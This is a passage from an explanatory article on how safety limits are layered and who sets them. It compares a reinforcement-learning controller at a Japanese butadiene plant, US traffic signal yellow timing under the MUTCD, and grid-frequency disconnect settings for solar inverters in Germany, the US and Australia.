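| Layer | What it does | Who sets the number |
|---|---|---|
| Level band | Keeps the liquid within 5 percent of its target in normal running | The plant's production team |
| Limits on the controller | Restrict its commands to the equipment's safe operating range | The plant's owner, from the equipment's specifications |
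| Alarms | Alert the staff when a reading passes a threshold | The plant's owner |
| Interlocks and emergency shutdown | Block an action or stop the process at a threshold | The plant's owner, from its study of the hazards |
| Manual override | Lets staff switch the controller off | Nobody; it depends on the staff's judgment |

The right-hand column is partly inference. According to Yokogawa's 2022 list of duties, JSR supplied the plant information, evaluated safety and worked out which safety systems the controller would need, while Yokogawa built and maintained the controller. The controller's output also had to stay within the equipment's allowable safe operating specifications, according to a Japanese government record of the project, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021). Whoever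 designed the tower and its valves set those specifications. The owner adopted them, and Yokogawa presumably put them into the software.

Missing the 5 percent band wastes steam or lowers quality long before it endangers anyone. The production team would like to tighten the band to about 2 percent to improve stability and reduce the staff's workload. Inside the band and the other limits, the reward determines how much stability the controller gives up to save steam. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning. The developer has real influence over that tradeoff even if the owner chooses every limit.

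The layers protect the plant better the more separate they are. The controller sends its commands through Yokogawa's CENTUM VP, which also runs the plant's ordinary control loops and contains some of the interlocks. The emergency shutoff devices are separate equipment that works alongside it. A fault in CENTUM VP could disable both the limits on the controller and some alarms, leaving only the shutoff devices. A shared sensor can also defeat more than one layer. If a level sensor reads too low, the controller will overfill the tower, and an interlock that uses the same sensor won't stop it.

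### What the Japanese authorities ask for

Japan's laws on high-pressure gas, fire and workplace safety applied to the plant before the controller was installed and still apply. The economy ministry, the labor ministry and the fire agency share supervision of such plants, and they jointly issued the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021). The guidelines don't relax any law, and they aren't binding. They make the plant's owner, rather than the software vendor, responsible for any explanation to the authorities. The fire agency sent them to prefectures and city fire departments with a notice, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (Fire and Disaster Management Agency, 2021), which has the legal status of advice.

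An owner who follows the guidelines first assesses how much harm a wrong decision by the AI could cause, and then how directly the AI's decisions affect the plant. These two assessments determine a level of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1, and higher levels have stricter development requirements. In the most serious cases, the owner must instead carry out a full assessment of all the safety systems involved.

| Worst result of a wrong decision | AI controls the plant directly | AI only advises |
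|---|---|---|
| Death or disabling injury, or direct damage of at least 100 million yen | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Lesser injury that needs treatment, or at least 10 million yen | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| A scratch, or less than 10 million yen | Full assessment | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 |

(The guidelines have another column for AI whose decisions a person confirms, and a gentler row for minor harm that people can easily avoid.)

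Connecting the controller directly to the valves moved it from the right-hand column to the stricter one, where even a scratch calls for a full assessment. But the guidelines also let the owner count independent safety systems when judging the worst result. If a reliable interlock would stop the process before any injury or damage, the AI may be at level 0. A safety filter (an "external safety mechanism" in the guidelines) lowers the level by at most one step, and only if it runs constantly and engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

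The government's record of the Yokkaichi project covers only the advisory stage, when the staff made the final decision. For the later stage there is a general statement in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* by Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, who said that Yokogawa had verified the model by referring to the guidelines. He did not give the resulting level. He also called for third-party guidelines to regulate what the company may deliver.

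Yokogawa's Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the trial, and JSR's Masataka Masutani, who agreed to it, had worked together on the committee that wrote the guidelines. The guidelines use a Yokogawa system for a butadiene plant as an illustration, and the economy ministry subsidized the trial. This overlap may have made the guidelines more practical, since few other people in Japan had tried to put such a controller into a plant. It also means that the developer and the operator later checked themselves against a standard they had helped write.

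In another project in the government's collection, ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks had an AI send commands directly to a plant. The project's safety goals included a warning whenever conditions fell outside the range the AI had trained on. The Yokkaichi list requires only stable output under various conditions, which is weaker because a controller's output can be stable but wrong.

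### Safety integrity levels

The full assessment comes from functional safety, the field that deals with equipment that has to respond correctly to keep people safe, such as a sensor and valve that cut off the feed to an overfull tower. The general international standard is IEC 61508. IEC 61511 adapts it to process industries such as oil refining and chemicals.

Under IEC 61511, the operator estimates how often each hazard would lead to an accident without protection. It also needs a target, which is the accident frequency it will tolerate. The standard requires a target but doesn't supply one, so the number comes from the law if the law sets one, and otherwise from the company. Protective equipment must then reduce the estimated frequency to the target or below.

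Suppose a tower would overflow once in 10 years without protection, and the operator will tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. Protection has to make overflows 500 times rarer. If a mechanical device makes them 10 times rarer, an automatic trip has to contribute a further factor of 50, so it may fail at most once in every 50 times the plant needs it, a probability of 0.02. IEC 61508 sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

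| Level | Chance of failure each time the plant needs the function | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function works continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

The trip in the example needs SIL 1. If the operator tolerated an overflow only once in 50,000 years, the permitted probability would fall to 0.002 and the trip would need SIL 2. The operator's tolerance for accidents therefore decides which of the standard's numbers applies. In the terms used earlier, IEC 61511 is largely a management-based rule that produces a performance standard for each trip.

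As the Japanese guidelines note, it is hard to set a target failure probability for software, so IEC 61508 instead lists techniques that developers should use at each safety integrity level (SIL), which is closer to a prescriptive rule. The table of design techniques in the 2010 edition of its software part, IEC 61508-3, includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration." It marks both as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation for or against them at SIL 1.

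A developer may use a technique marked "not recommended" after justifying it to the safety assessor, so the table does not ban AI, as people sometimes assume. Its AI entry covers software that diagnoses and corrects faults, and dynamic reconfiguration means moving a task to working parts of a computer when other parts fail. Neither describes a reinforcement learning controller very well, even one that learns online. The table also applies only to software with a safety function, and ENEOS Materials gave its controller none. The Japanese guidelines are stricter and prohibit machine learning in any function that needs SIL 2 or higher.

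Newer documents address AI directly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control. The Yokkaichi tower is an example of the third. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. A planned series, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, keeps the same three arrangements. The series was still unfinished in spring 2026. Part 3, which gives examples, was a committee draft, and ISO/IEC closed comments on it on April 11.

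### What four clean years can prove

Engineers can read an ordinary control program and trace why it acts as it does. They have much less to read in a learned policy, so they must rely more on its operating record for evidence, though a clean record proves less than most people would expect.

Suppose dangerous failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

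$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were any higher, the chance of a clean run of n hours would be less than 5 percent.

| Clean hours | Duration | 95% upper bound per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 | 35 days | 0.0036 | 12 days |
| 35,000 | 4 years | 0.000086 | 16 months |
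| 300,000 | 34 years | 0.00001 | 11 years |

After the trial in early 2022, the data could not rule out an average of one dangerous failure every 12 days. The months of checking beforehand gave good reason to think the true rate was far lower, but 840 hours of operation were too few to show it. Four years without a dangerous failure lower the upper bound on the rate by a factor of about 40, but it is still more than eight times 0.00001 per hour, the loosest rate that IEC 61508 accepts for a function that works continuously. Showing that the rate is below that limit would take about 34 years without a dangerous failure, and showing SIL 2 would take about 340. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of operating hours, and so increases the 34 years to 54.

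The calculation also favors the controller by assuming that the same policy ran throughout under similar conditions. According to Yokogawa's account of the project, a new, more stable version of the model took over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. But according to the company's 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown. If the new version did start in April 2022, the count loses only the first few months. But the plant's team was also working on a further version, and strictly, n returns to zero when that version takes over. Experience with the old version is surely still relevant, but the formula doesn't show how much weight to give it.

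Ten identical towers with identical controllers could collect 300,000 hours in about three and a half years. But the Yokkaichi controller learned on a model of one particular tower, and the Japanese guidelines require a separate assessment for each plant. A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time could produce the hours in under two weeks, but the simulator's errors would carry over into the data.

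Under IEC 61511, the operator may not assume that even a conventional controller causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours (again 0.00001 per hour), unless the controller itself meets the standard. So a plant needs separate protection even with a well-understood controller. The case for separate protection is stronger with a learned controller, because its owner may not be able to demonstrate even that modest rate.

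### Why the strict limit belongs elsewhere

An independent trip needs much less evidence, because it does so little. It compares a reading with a fixed threshold and closes a valve. Its sensor and valve are standard parts, and manufacturers and plants have failure records for thousands of similar ones. Engineers can also test it on purpose, which limits how long a hidden fault can last. If hidden faults occur at a rate f and the plant tests the trip at intervals of T, the average chance that the trip is out of order when needed is roughly

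$$\frac{fT}{2}$$

because a fault goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. With one hidden fault in 100 years and a test every year, that is 0.01 × 1 / 2, or 0.005, which is within SIL 2.

If every dangerous failure of the controller would cause an accident unless the trip worked, the accident rate is the rate of those failures multiplied by the probability that the trip fails. The four-year bound on dangerous failures is 0.000086 per hour, or about 0.75 per year. If the operator tolerates one accident in 1,000 years, the trip may fail at most once in 750 times, a probability of 0.0013. Testing the trip every three months would achieve this with the same parts. Without the trip, the controller would have needed about 26 million hours, or 3,000 years, without a dangerous failure to support the same claim.

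After only 840 hours, the bound is much worse, at about 31 failures a year. The trip could then be allowed to fail at most once in 31,000 uses, which would put it in the SIL 4 range if the per-use column still applied, but that column is for functions the plant needs no more than once a year. Operators of process plants avoid designs that need a SIL 4 trip. A separate trip therefore doesn't remove the need to check the controller first, and six months of typing in recommendations by hand was a sensible use of time.

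The separation also lets the developer, Yokogawa, replace the policy without proving the strict limit again, provided the new version doesn't trigger the trip more often or create a hazard the trip wasn't designed for. The operator can keep control of the threshold without understanding the policy. It sets the trip to activate with some margin before damage would occur, as nuclear plants do under much more formal rules. Aviation engineers use a related arrangement, run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor takes over from a complicated controller.

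### Harm that sets off no alarm

An interlock responds to readings that indicate immediate danger. Much of the damage a bad policy could do to a distillation tower would never produce such a reading. The staff used to adjust the valves about 96 times a day. A controller that moved them thousands of times a day might hold the level well but wear them out in a year. Repeated heating and cooling can also gradually fatigue metal, even if every temperature stays within its limit. Unless someone anticipates this slow damage and sets a limit on the total, such as a number of valve movements per day, the staff will have to find it during maintenance.

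Safety systems also don't protect against poor product. Butadiene below the required purity is hard to sell but not dangerous, so the plant depends on its own quality checks and on the reward that Yokogawa designed. According to the Japanese guidelines, restarting a plant after an unexpected shutdown is expensive even if nobody was in danger. A controller that kept driving the tower to its trip point would therefore be useless in practice, even if the safety system prevented accidents.

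A harder problem is that the owner chose the interlocks for hazards it had identified in a plant where people moved the valves. Staff at Yokkaichi say the controller sometimes does things no human would think of, and they have learned from watching it. But unfamiliar operation can also take equipment into conditions the original hazard study did not cover. The guidelines call for owners to manage the changes that come with a new AI system but leave the method to other standards.

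The manual override works only if people notice that something is wrong. The phone calls during the 35-day run suggest that this can be difficult, because the staff couldn't easily tell a clever adjustment from a mistaken one. They have since grown comfortable with the controller, and one of them rates its reliability at 100 percent. If they have to switch it off, someone will again have to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, probably with much less recent practice than the staff had in 2022.

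## Traffic signals: fixed times written into national rules

Drivers and pedestrians can't inspect a traffic signal before they rely on it, and they may meet dozens in a day. US signals therefore take many of their limits from a public document, the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, instead of leaving them all to the owner, as at the Yokkaichi plant. An adaptive controller may lengthen or shorten the greens as traffic changes, but it has much less freedom over the intervals that separate one stream of traffic from the next. The manual itself sets relatively few numbers. For the yellow light, it mainly specifies who calculates the duration and when that duration may change.

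### What binds and what only guides

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the manual and places every statement in it under one of four headings (FHWA, 2023). A Standard is mandatory, and engineers may depart from it only in limited cases at a particular location, after a documented study. Guidance is recommended practice, which an engineer may set aside on professional judgment. An Option gives permission, and Support gives information. Every state has adopted the manual in some form, and a state with its own version has two years to match each federal change. The current text is the 11th edition with a revision dated December 2025 (Federal Register, 2026).

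WisDOT, Wisconsin's transportation department, publishes the signal rules in its state version. Its wording on yellow lights matches the revised federal text in roundabout-tech's *Part 4F Steady Stop and Go Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, a copy from a maker of AI signals. The main timing rules are these:

| Subject | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the yellow | Engineers determine it "using engineering practices" | Standard |
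| Range of the yellow | 3 to 6 seconds | Guidance |
| Changes to the yellow | None from cycle to cycle within one timing plan | Standard |
| Red clearance (a pause after yellow before other traffic gets a green) | Generally no shortening or skipping from cycle to cycle | Standard |
| Walking speed for pedestrian clearance | 3.5 feet per second | Guidance |
| Steady Don't Walk before conflicting traffic moves | At least 2 seconds | Standard |
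| Walk signal | At least 7 seconds, or as little as 4 where pedestrians don't need 7 | Guidance, with an Option |

The best-known numbers, 3 to 6 seconds and 3.5 feet per second, are only Guidance, but mandatory rules can depend on them. On a 70-foot crossing, a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second gives a clearance time of 20 seconds. Once the engineer has calculated that time, a Standard requires the flashing and steady Don't Walk signals to last at least that long in total before conflicting traffic moves.

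Someone who walks at 3 feet per second and steps off the curb just as the Walk signal ends will still be 10 feet from the other side after 20 seconds. The manual recommends considering a lower speed where slow walkers or wheelchair users often cross. With a 7-second Walk signal added to the 20 seconds, one pedestrian can hold up the main road for 27 seconds. A controller rewarded for reducing delay would gain most from breaking the rule at a quiet side street like this, so the limit's shadow price is highest there.

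### Where 4.3 seconds comes from

The yellow has to last long enough that every driver can either stop or reach the stop line before the red. Suppose a driver approaches at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a comfortable deceleration a. The car needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. A driver who is any closer than that when the yellow appears has to keep going, and at constant speed the longest such trip takes

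$$Y = \frac{vt + v^2/2a}{v} = t + \frac{v}{2a}$$

On a road where traffic moves at 45 mph, or 66 feet per second, a driver who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 10 ft/s² needs 284 feet to stop. The yellow calculated from these values is 1 + 66/20, or 4.3 seconds. If the yellow lasted only 3 seconds, a driver could cover 198 feet before the red. Anyone between 198 and 284 feet from the line when the light changed could neither stop comfortably nor reach the line in time. Yet the manual's recommended range includes 3 seconds, so drivers on this road depend on the engineer's calculation to protect them.

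The manual's section on yellow intervals doesn't give the formula or any of its inputs. State and city agencies choose those. DDOT, the transportation department in Washington, DC, uses a 1-second reaction time, adds 5 mph to the posted speed and allows no yellow below 4 seconds. FDOT, its counterpart in Florida, in a presentation from about 2013, used a 1.4-second reaction time, the posted speed and a minimum of 3.4 seconds. Assuming a deceleration of 10 ft/s² in both places, the results are:

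| Posted speed | Formula with 1 second and posted speed | Washington, DC | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 2.8 s | 4.0 s | 3.4 s |
| 35 mph | 3.6 s | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 45 mph | 4.3 s | 4.7 s | 4.7 s |

The two agencies agree on yellow times for the faster roads, although one adds its margin to the speed and the other to the reaction time. On a 25 mph street, their times differ because of their minimums. FHWA associates well-timed yellows with 36 to 50 percent less red-light running and 8 to 14 percent fewer crashes. The city that picks the inputs may have a financial interest in them, because a shorter yellow can bring in more red-light camera fines.

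### What an adaptive system may change

Signal controllers mostly vary the length of the greens. The *Traffic Control Systems Handbook* describes actuated control, in which detectors in the road extend a green between a minimum and a maximum as cars arrive, while the yellow, the red clearance and the flashing Don't Walk keep fixed lengths. A system that coordinates several intersections usually has three more settings, which *Local Controller Parameters* lists as cycle length (the time for one full round of the signals), offset (the delay between the start of one intersection's cycle and the next one's) and split (the share of the cycle that each movement gets). The yellow is a local setting and isn't part of this coordination.

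SCOOT, developed by British researchers, and SCATS, from Sydney, adjust those three settings as traffic changes. Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University, continually works out a schedule of greens for each intersection. In the US, none of these systems may change the length of the yellow from cycle to cycle. Even a fire engine that triggers its own green can't shorten the yellow, though under the manual, the signal may cut short a pedestrian's crossing time in that case. A bus with signal priority can't shorten the yellow or the pedestrian clearance.

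Under the rule on red clearance, the controller may extend the pause for a cycle if detectors predict that a car is about to run the red, but it can't normally make the pause shorter than the engineer's figure. This lets an adaptive controller respond to danger without allowing it to reduce safety to move traffic faster.

The rule on yellows forbids changing their length within one timing plan, but an Option allows different plans on the same controller to have different yellows. Signals commonly switch plans for the rush hour or the night. Software that could choose plans every few minutes could vary the yellow while technically complying with the rule, although an engineer would still have had to work out each value.

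### The conflict monitor

The manual also requires a conflict monitor, an independent safety system that switches the intersection to flashing lights when something is wrong. The typical monitor described in Eberle Design's *Rae MMU2-1600G Series User manual* (2020) is a separate unit in the roadside cabinet. It measures the voltage on the wires that feed the lamps, so it can detect a faulty switch as well as a bad command from the controller.

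The monitor has 16 channels, each for one set of lights, so there are 120 possible pairs (16 × 15 / 2). A removable card has a place for a wire jumper for each pair. A technician solders a jumper wherever two channels may safely have a green, yellow or Walk signal together, and the monitor treats every other pair as a conflict. If conflicting lights come on together for long enough, a relay switches the signals to flashing. The relay needs power to stay in its normal position, so a long enough power failure in the monitor also makes the signals flash. In Texas, TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* calls for flashing red in every direction after such a fault.

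A learned controller can't resolder the card. It would also have trouble changing the monitor's other settings over a network, because the network port is read-only until someone presses a button on the front of the unit.

The monitor also checks for short yellows, but less precisely. It follows TS 2, a standard from the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, whose current edition is *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2021). The minimum yellow usually quoted for TS 2 is 2.7 seconds, so at that setting the monitor would catch a 2-second yellow but not a controller that cut the yellow on the 45 mph road from 4.3 seconds to 3. A technician can also turn the check off for any channel, as the maker advises for pedestrian signals. The hardware protects well against conflicting greens, but the length of the yellow on a particular road depends mostly on the controller's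 settings and whoever entered them.

### How an engineer in Oregon changed the formula

The formula for the length of a yellow light assumes that drivers go straight through at a constant speed. A driver turning left has to slow down first, and so needs longer to reach the line. Denos Gazis, Robert Herman and Alexei Maradudin proposed the formula in 1960 and noted this limitation, according to the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE, 2023), a professional body. ITE put the formula in its handbook in 1965, and states generally came to rely on it without allowing for turns.

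In 2013, Mats Järlström's spouse got a ticket from a red-light camera (The News Wheel, *Oregon Engineer's New Traffic Light Timing Formula Means Longer Yellow Lights*). Järlström, who had a background in electrical engineering, looked into how engineers time yellow lights and found a problem with how their formula handled turns. Oregon's engineering board fined him $500 for criticizing signal timing in public without an engineering license, according to the Institute for Justice's *Oregon Engineer Makes History With New Traffic Light Timing Formula* (2020). The institute represented him, so its account is partisan, but Maradudin, one of the formula's inventors, agreed with him on the technical point and wrote to ITE that engineers could not apply the formula to turning lanes. Järlström and others appealed against ITE's proposed guidance, and the appeal panel suggested that ITE reconsider.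 ITE announced in February 2020 that it had adopted his version, and it published new guidelines in March.

The new formula gives turning drivers time to slow from v to a turning speed w before they enter the intersection:

$$Y = t + \frac{v-w}{a} + \frac{w}{2a}$$

If w equals v, this reduces to the old formula. For a driver who slows from 45 to 20 mph, with the same reaction time and deceleration as before, the new formula gives 6.1 seconds. With the old yellow of 4.3 seconds, such a driver who was just too close to stop would be 54 feet short of the line when the light turned red. But 6.1 seconds is slightly above the manual's recommended maximum of 6, so an engineer who adopts the corrected formula may have to justify departing from another published number.

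The new formula may also overcorrect. *Determining Yellow Change and Clearance Intervals for Left-Turning Phases* (Jerome, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared it with the recorded movements of connected vehicles. The study found that the formula makes the yellow too long and the red clearance too short for left turns, and proposed another formula.

The new guidelines came seven years after the ticket and 55 years after the handbook that spread the old formula. Monitoring the controllers would not have revealed the error, because they were displaying exactly the yellow times that engineers had entered. An outsider found the error by checking the algebra, which was possible because the formula was public.

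ITE could make the change without a new federal rule because the binding text refers only to engineering practices. For the same reason, ITE's decision didn't force any agency to change its signals. Brenneis (2020) points out in *New ITE guidelines for yellow light timing* that no federal standard fixes the length of a yellow light. States can be slow too. Caltrans (2018) reports that California's manual had no binding minimum for turn-only movements because a committee had run out of time and postponed the question. Colorado has since drawn on ITE's work for its own guidance, CDOT's *Vehicle Change and Clearance Interval Guidelines* (2024).

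### Learned controllers on the road

Much recent research on learned signal control still takes place in simulators. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a controller that allocates green time reduced delay by 46 percent compared with fixed times and 34 percent compared with actuated control, averaged over five runs with medium traffic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) used a tougher comparison, an actuated controller that engineers had already optimized, and found reductions of 11 to 32 percent depending on the movement. It also warns that such controllers aren't ready for use on real streets, partly because researchers haven't tested them enough under changing traffic.

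*Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated a real road with seven intersections. Its learned controllers chose which traffic movements got the next green and did better than the signal timings in use on that road. They were robust when the researchers raised traffic volume by 5 percent or lowered it by 10 percent. A crash or a football match could easily change traffic volume by more than that.

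A controller that only divides green time or picks the next movement cannot shorten a yellow light. But few cars enter the intersection during the several seconds each switch takes, so a longer yellow gives the controller an incentive to switch less often.

Reinforcement learning has been used on a public highway for a related task, setting variable speed limits. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 controllers that were trained in a traffic simulator and then deployed along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, starting in March 2024. In six months they made about 35 million decisions. Correct warnings of slow traffic ahead improved by 14 percent, and the delay in responding to unexpected congestion fell by 75 percent. The crash rate fell by 26 percent, but Zhang and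 colleagues call that figure preliminary, and crash numbers vary enough that six months is a short time to judge it. These controllers choose the speeds on the signs, so they have no yellow or pedestrian interval to alter.

A developer who wanted a controller to set a new yellow time every cycle would need an exception to a Standard. FHWA can approve experiments, but only the agency or toll authority that operates a public road can apply to run one there. The application needs an evaluation plan and either comparison sites or a reason for not having them. The agency must report every six months, stop if it finds the experiment is causing safety concerns, and restore the site within three months of the experiment ending. For a new device or a new use of an existing one, the agency, the manufacturer and the supplier must also declare that it is in the public domain, though the manufacturer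 can still protect the device's circuitry.

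## Solar inverters: permitted ranges, utility choices and settings found wrong

A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Its software also determines when to disconnect from the grid, based on voltage and frequency. Voltage varies from street to street, but frequency is practically the same from Portugal to Poland, so a bad frequency limit can do wider damage than a badly timed yellow light, which endangers people at only one intersection. In Germany, so many inverters were set to disconnect at the same frequency (hundreds of thousands) that a limit harmless in any one of them endangered the whole European grid.

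### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles per second. The frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. Grid operators try to keep it within 0.2 Hz of 50. The old German connection rules required generators on the low-voltage network, which supplies homes and small businesses, to disconnect at 50.2 Hz, according to the *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) by FNN, the technical body that writes those rules.

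Quick disconnection makes sense locally. If a street loses its link to the grid and solar panels keep its wires live, they can electrocute a repair worker who thinks the power is off. When there is too much electricity, losing a few small generators even helps the grid slightly.

By 2011, about 315,000 solar systems needed new settings, according to FNN, with a combined capacity of 9 gigawatts (GW). On a sunny day, a surplus that pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz could have shut off most of that power at once and turned the surplus into a shortage. Grid operators across continental Europe together hold about 3 GW of fast reserve, so losing even half of the 9 GW could have used it up. If the frequency then fell to 49 Hz, the grid would have started cutting off customers automatically. ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, warned in *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region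 Security* (2014) that a single threshold shared by many units can endanger the whole interconnected system. In *Dispersed generation and security of supply in the region of Continental Europe* (2015), it added that the reserves would no longer suffice if large shares of small generators disconnected.

Raising everyone's limit to 50.5 Hz would only have moved the problem to 50.5 Hz. The retrofit ordinance, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), instead gave technicians a list to work down:

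1. Update the inverter to the 2011 connection rules, under which its output falls gradually as the frequency rises.
2. If that would require a new inverter, program an older version of the gradual curve.
3. If that would also require a new inverter, keep the sudden cutoff but move it to an assigned frequency between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz.
4. If even that is impossible, leave the inverter alone.

A typical curve starts at 50.2 Hz and has a slope of 5 percent, so output would fall from full to zero over 5 percent of 50 Hz, or 2.5 Hz. At 50.7 Hz, an inverter with this curve has cut its output by a fifth. The assigned cutoffs reduce total output in steps, at 16 possible frequencies 0.05 Hz apart. FNN expected the curves to cover about 4 GW, which leaves roughly 5 GW for the cutoffs. If that capacity is spread evenly, each step removes about 0.3 GW, which the reserve can easily absorb.

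No owner or manufacturer could have chosen a good cutoff for a single inverter, because the right value depends on the cutoffs of all the other inverters. The ordinance therefore required the transmission operators to assign the cutoffs and spread them evenly over the affected capacity in each control zone.

Correcting the setting after installation was slow. FNN estimated the cost at 65 to 175 million euros, or roughly 200 to 550 euros per system, and expected technicians to have to visit most sites. The ordinance made the local network operators responsible and let them recover half of their additional costs through network charges. The last deadline was the end of 2014. That August, pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that technicians had finished about half of some 400,000 systems, and that the work was delayed because so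 many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers had to cooperate.

*Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* (Döring, Beier and colleagues, 2018), a review for the German economy ministry, gives the size of the solar program as about 500,000 systems and 14.5 GW. This is higher than earlier counts, though it includes some systems on the medium-voltage network that FNN hadn't counted. The 50.2 Hz retrofit was complete by then, but technicians couldn't change some inverters, and nobody had reliable records for others. Döring and colleagues estimated that between 2.65 and 3.35 GW on the low-voltage network could still disconnect at a critical frequency. ENTSO-E's ceiling for Germany was 3.16 GW, so after six years of work Germany was close to the ceiling but couldn't be sure it was below it.

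The industry association BSW-Solar (2025) rejects claims that sudden mass disconnection above 50.2 Hz is still a danger. It has an interest in saying so, but the 2018 estimates give its position some support for Germany. Elsewhere in Europe, only Italy had carried out a comparable program by 2018, while France and Belgium preferred to wait for the old inverters to wear out.

Germany also had the same problem at low frequency. Many wind, biomass and other plants would disconnect when the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, which would make a shortage worse. The economy ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services* put the capacity at risk at 27 GW in about 21,000 plants. A second retrofit program began in 2015.

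### Defaults and ranges in the American standard

The American standard for small generators, IEEE 1547-2018, gives each limit a default value and a permitted range, and the local utility may choose any value within the range. The 2003 version set the same requirements for everyone. IEEE, an engineering association, can't impose its standards, so a state utility commission, a city or the board of a cooperative has to adopt them. NERC's *Bulk Power System Reliability Perspectives on the Adoption of IEEE 1547-2018* (2023), a guideline from the organization that oversees grid reliability in North America, estimates that adoption will take about two years of negotiation.

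North American grids run at 60 Hz. The standard has two limits for high frequency:

| Limit | Default | Permitted frequency | Permitted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.2 Hz, disconnect within 300 seconds | 61.0 to 66.0 Hz | 180 to 1,000 seconds |
| Second | 62.0 Hz, disconnect within 0.16 seconds | 61.8 to 66.0 Hz | 0.16 to 1,000 seconds |

If the frequency rises to 61.5 Hz and stays there, an inverter with the default settings must disconnect within five minutes, which gives grid operators some time to deal with the surplus. Above 62 Hz, it must disconnect within 0.16 seconds, or about ten cycles. The utility may lower the first limit as far as 61.0 Hz and 180 seconds, or raise it as far as 66.0 Hz and 1,000 seconds. It may not choose 60.24 Hz, the equivalent of Germany's 50.2 Hz on a 60 Hz grid.

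The inverter also has to reduce its output before it reaches the limit. By default, the reduction starts 0.036 Hz above 60 and has a slope of 5 percent, so at frequency f it is

$$\frac{f - 60.036}{60 \times 0.05}$$

as a share of rated power. At 61.2 Hz this comes to 39 percent. If every utility keeps the defaults, all inverters still share the same threshold, as they did in Germany. The grid is safer because the threshold is much further from normal operation, the inverters wait before disconnecting, and they have already given up part of their output by then.

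A setting within the permitted range can still cause problems for someone. Local utilities tend to want inverters to disconnect quickly, to protect line workers and the public, while reliability coordinators, who look after the regional grid, want them to stay connected through brief disturbances. For one class of inverter, the default is to disconnect within 10 seconds if the voltage falls below 70 percent of normal. The utility may raise the voltage threshold to as much as 88 percent and shorten the time to as little as 2 seconds. Massachusetts requires 88 percent and 2 seconds, the permitted settings most likely to disconnect an inverter. An inverter there can comply with the standard and still disconnect during a voltage dip that it would ride through under the default settings.

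The owner of an installed inverter can't choose a new frequency limit alone. *Clause-by-Clause Summary of Requirements in IEEE Standard 1547-2018* (Narang, Ingram and colleagues, 2020) lists this as a decision for the utility and the reliability coordinator. Every inverter must allow adjustments in the field, and a change to its protection settings or software can trigger new verification. A learned controller whose policy kept changing would presumably trigger it repeatedly. Someone without permission to choose a setting may still be able to change it, because the inverter accepts new settings through its communications port and the standard has no specific cybersecurity requirements. Somebody else therefore has to make sure that only authorized people can use the port.

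The manufacturer has the inverter certified under UL 1741, an American product safety standard. A laboratory tests a representative unit, and the manufacturer then tests each unit it makes. In March 2023, five years after IEEE published its standard, NERC expected most manufacturers to finish certification that spring and summer. The certificate shows that a model can follow the required settings, but somebody still has to enter the right ones at each house.

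### What Australia found on its roofs

Australia had trouble with this last step. The 2020 edition of AS/NZS 4777.2, the Australian and New Zealand standard for small inverters, tightened the requirements for staying connected during disturbances. New and replacement inverters had to comply from 18 December 2021, according to *Review into CER technical standards* (2023) by AEMC, the commission that writes the rules of the national electricity market. The review also reports, using figures from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid, that about 65 percent of new installations in the first quarter of 2022 did not have the required settings.

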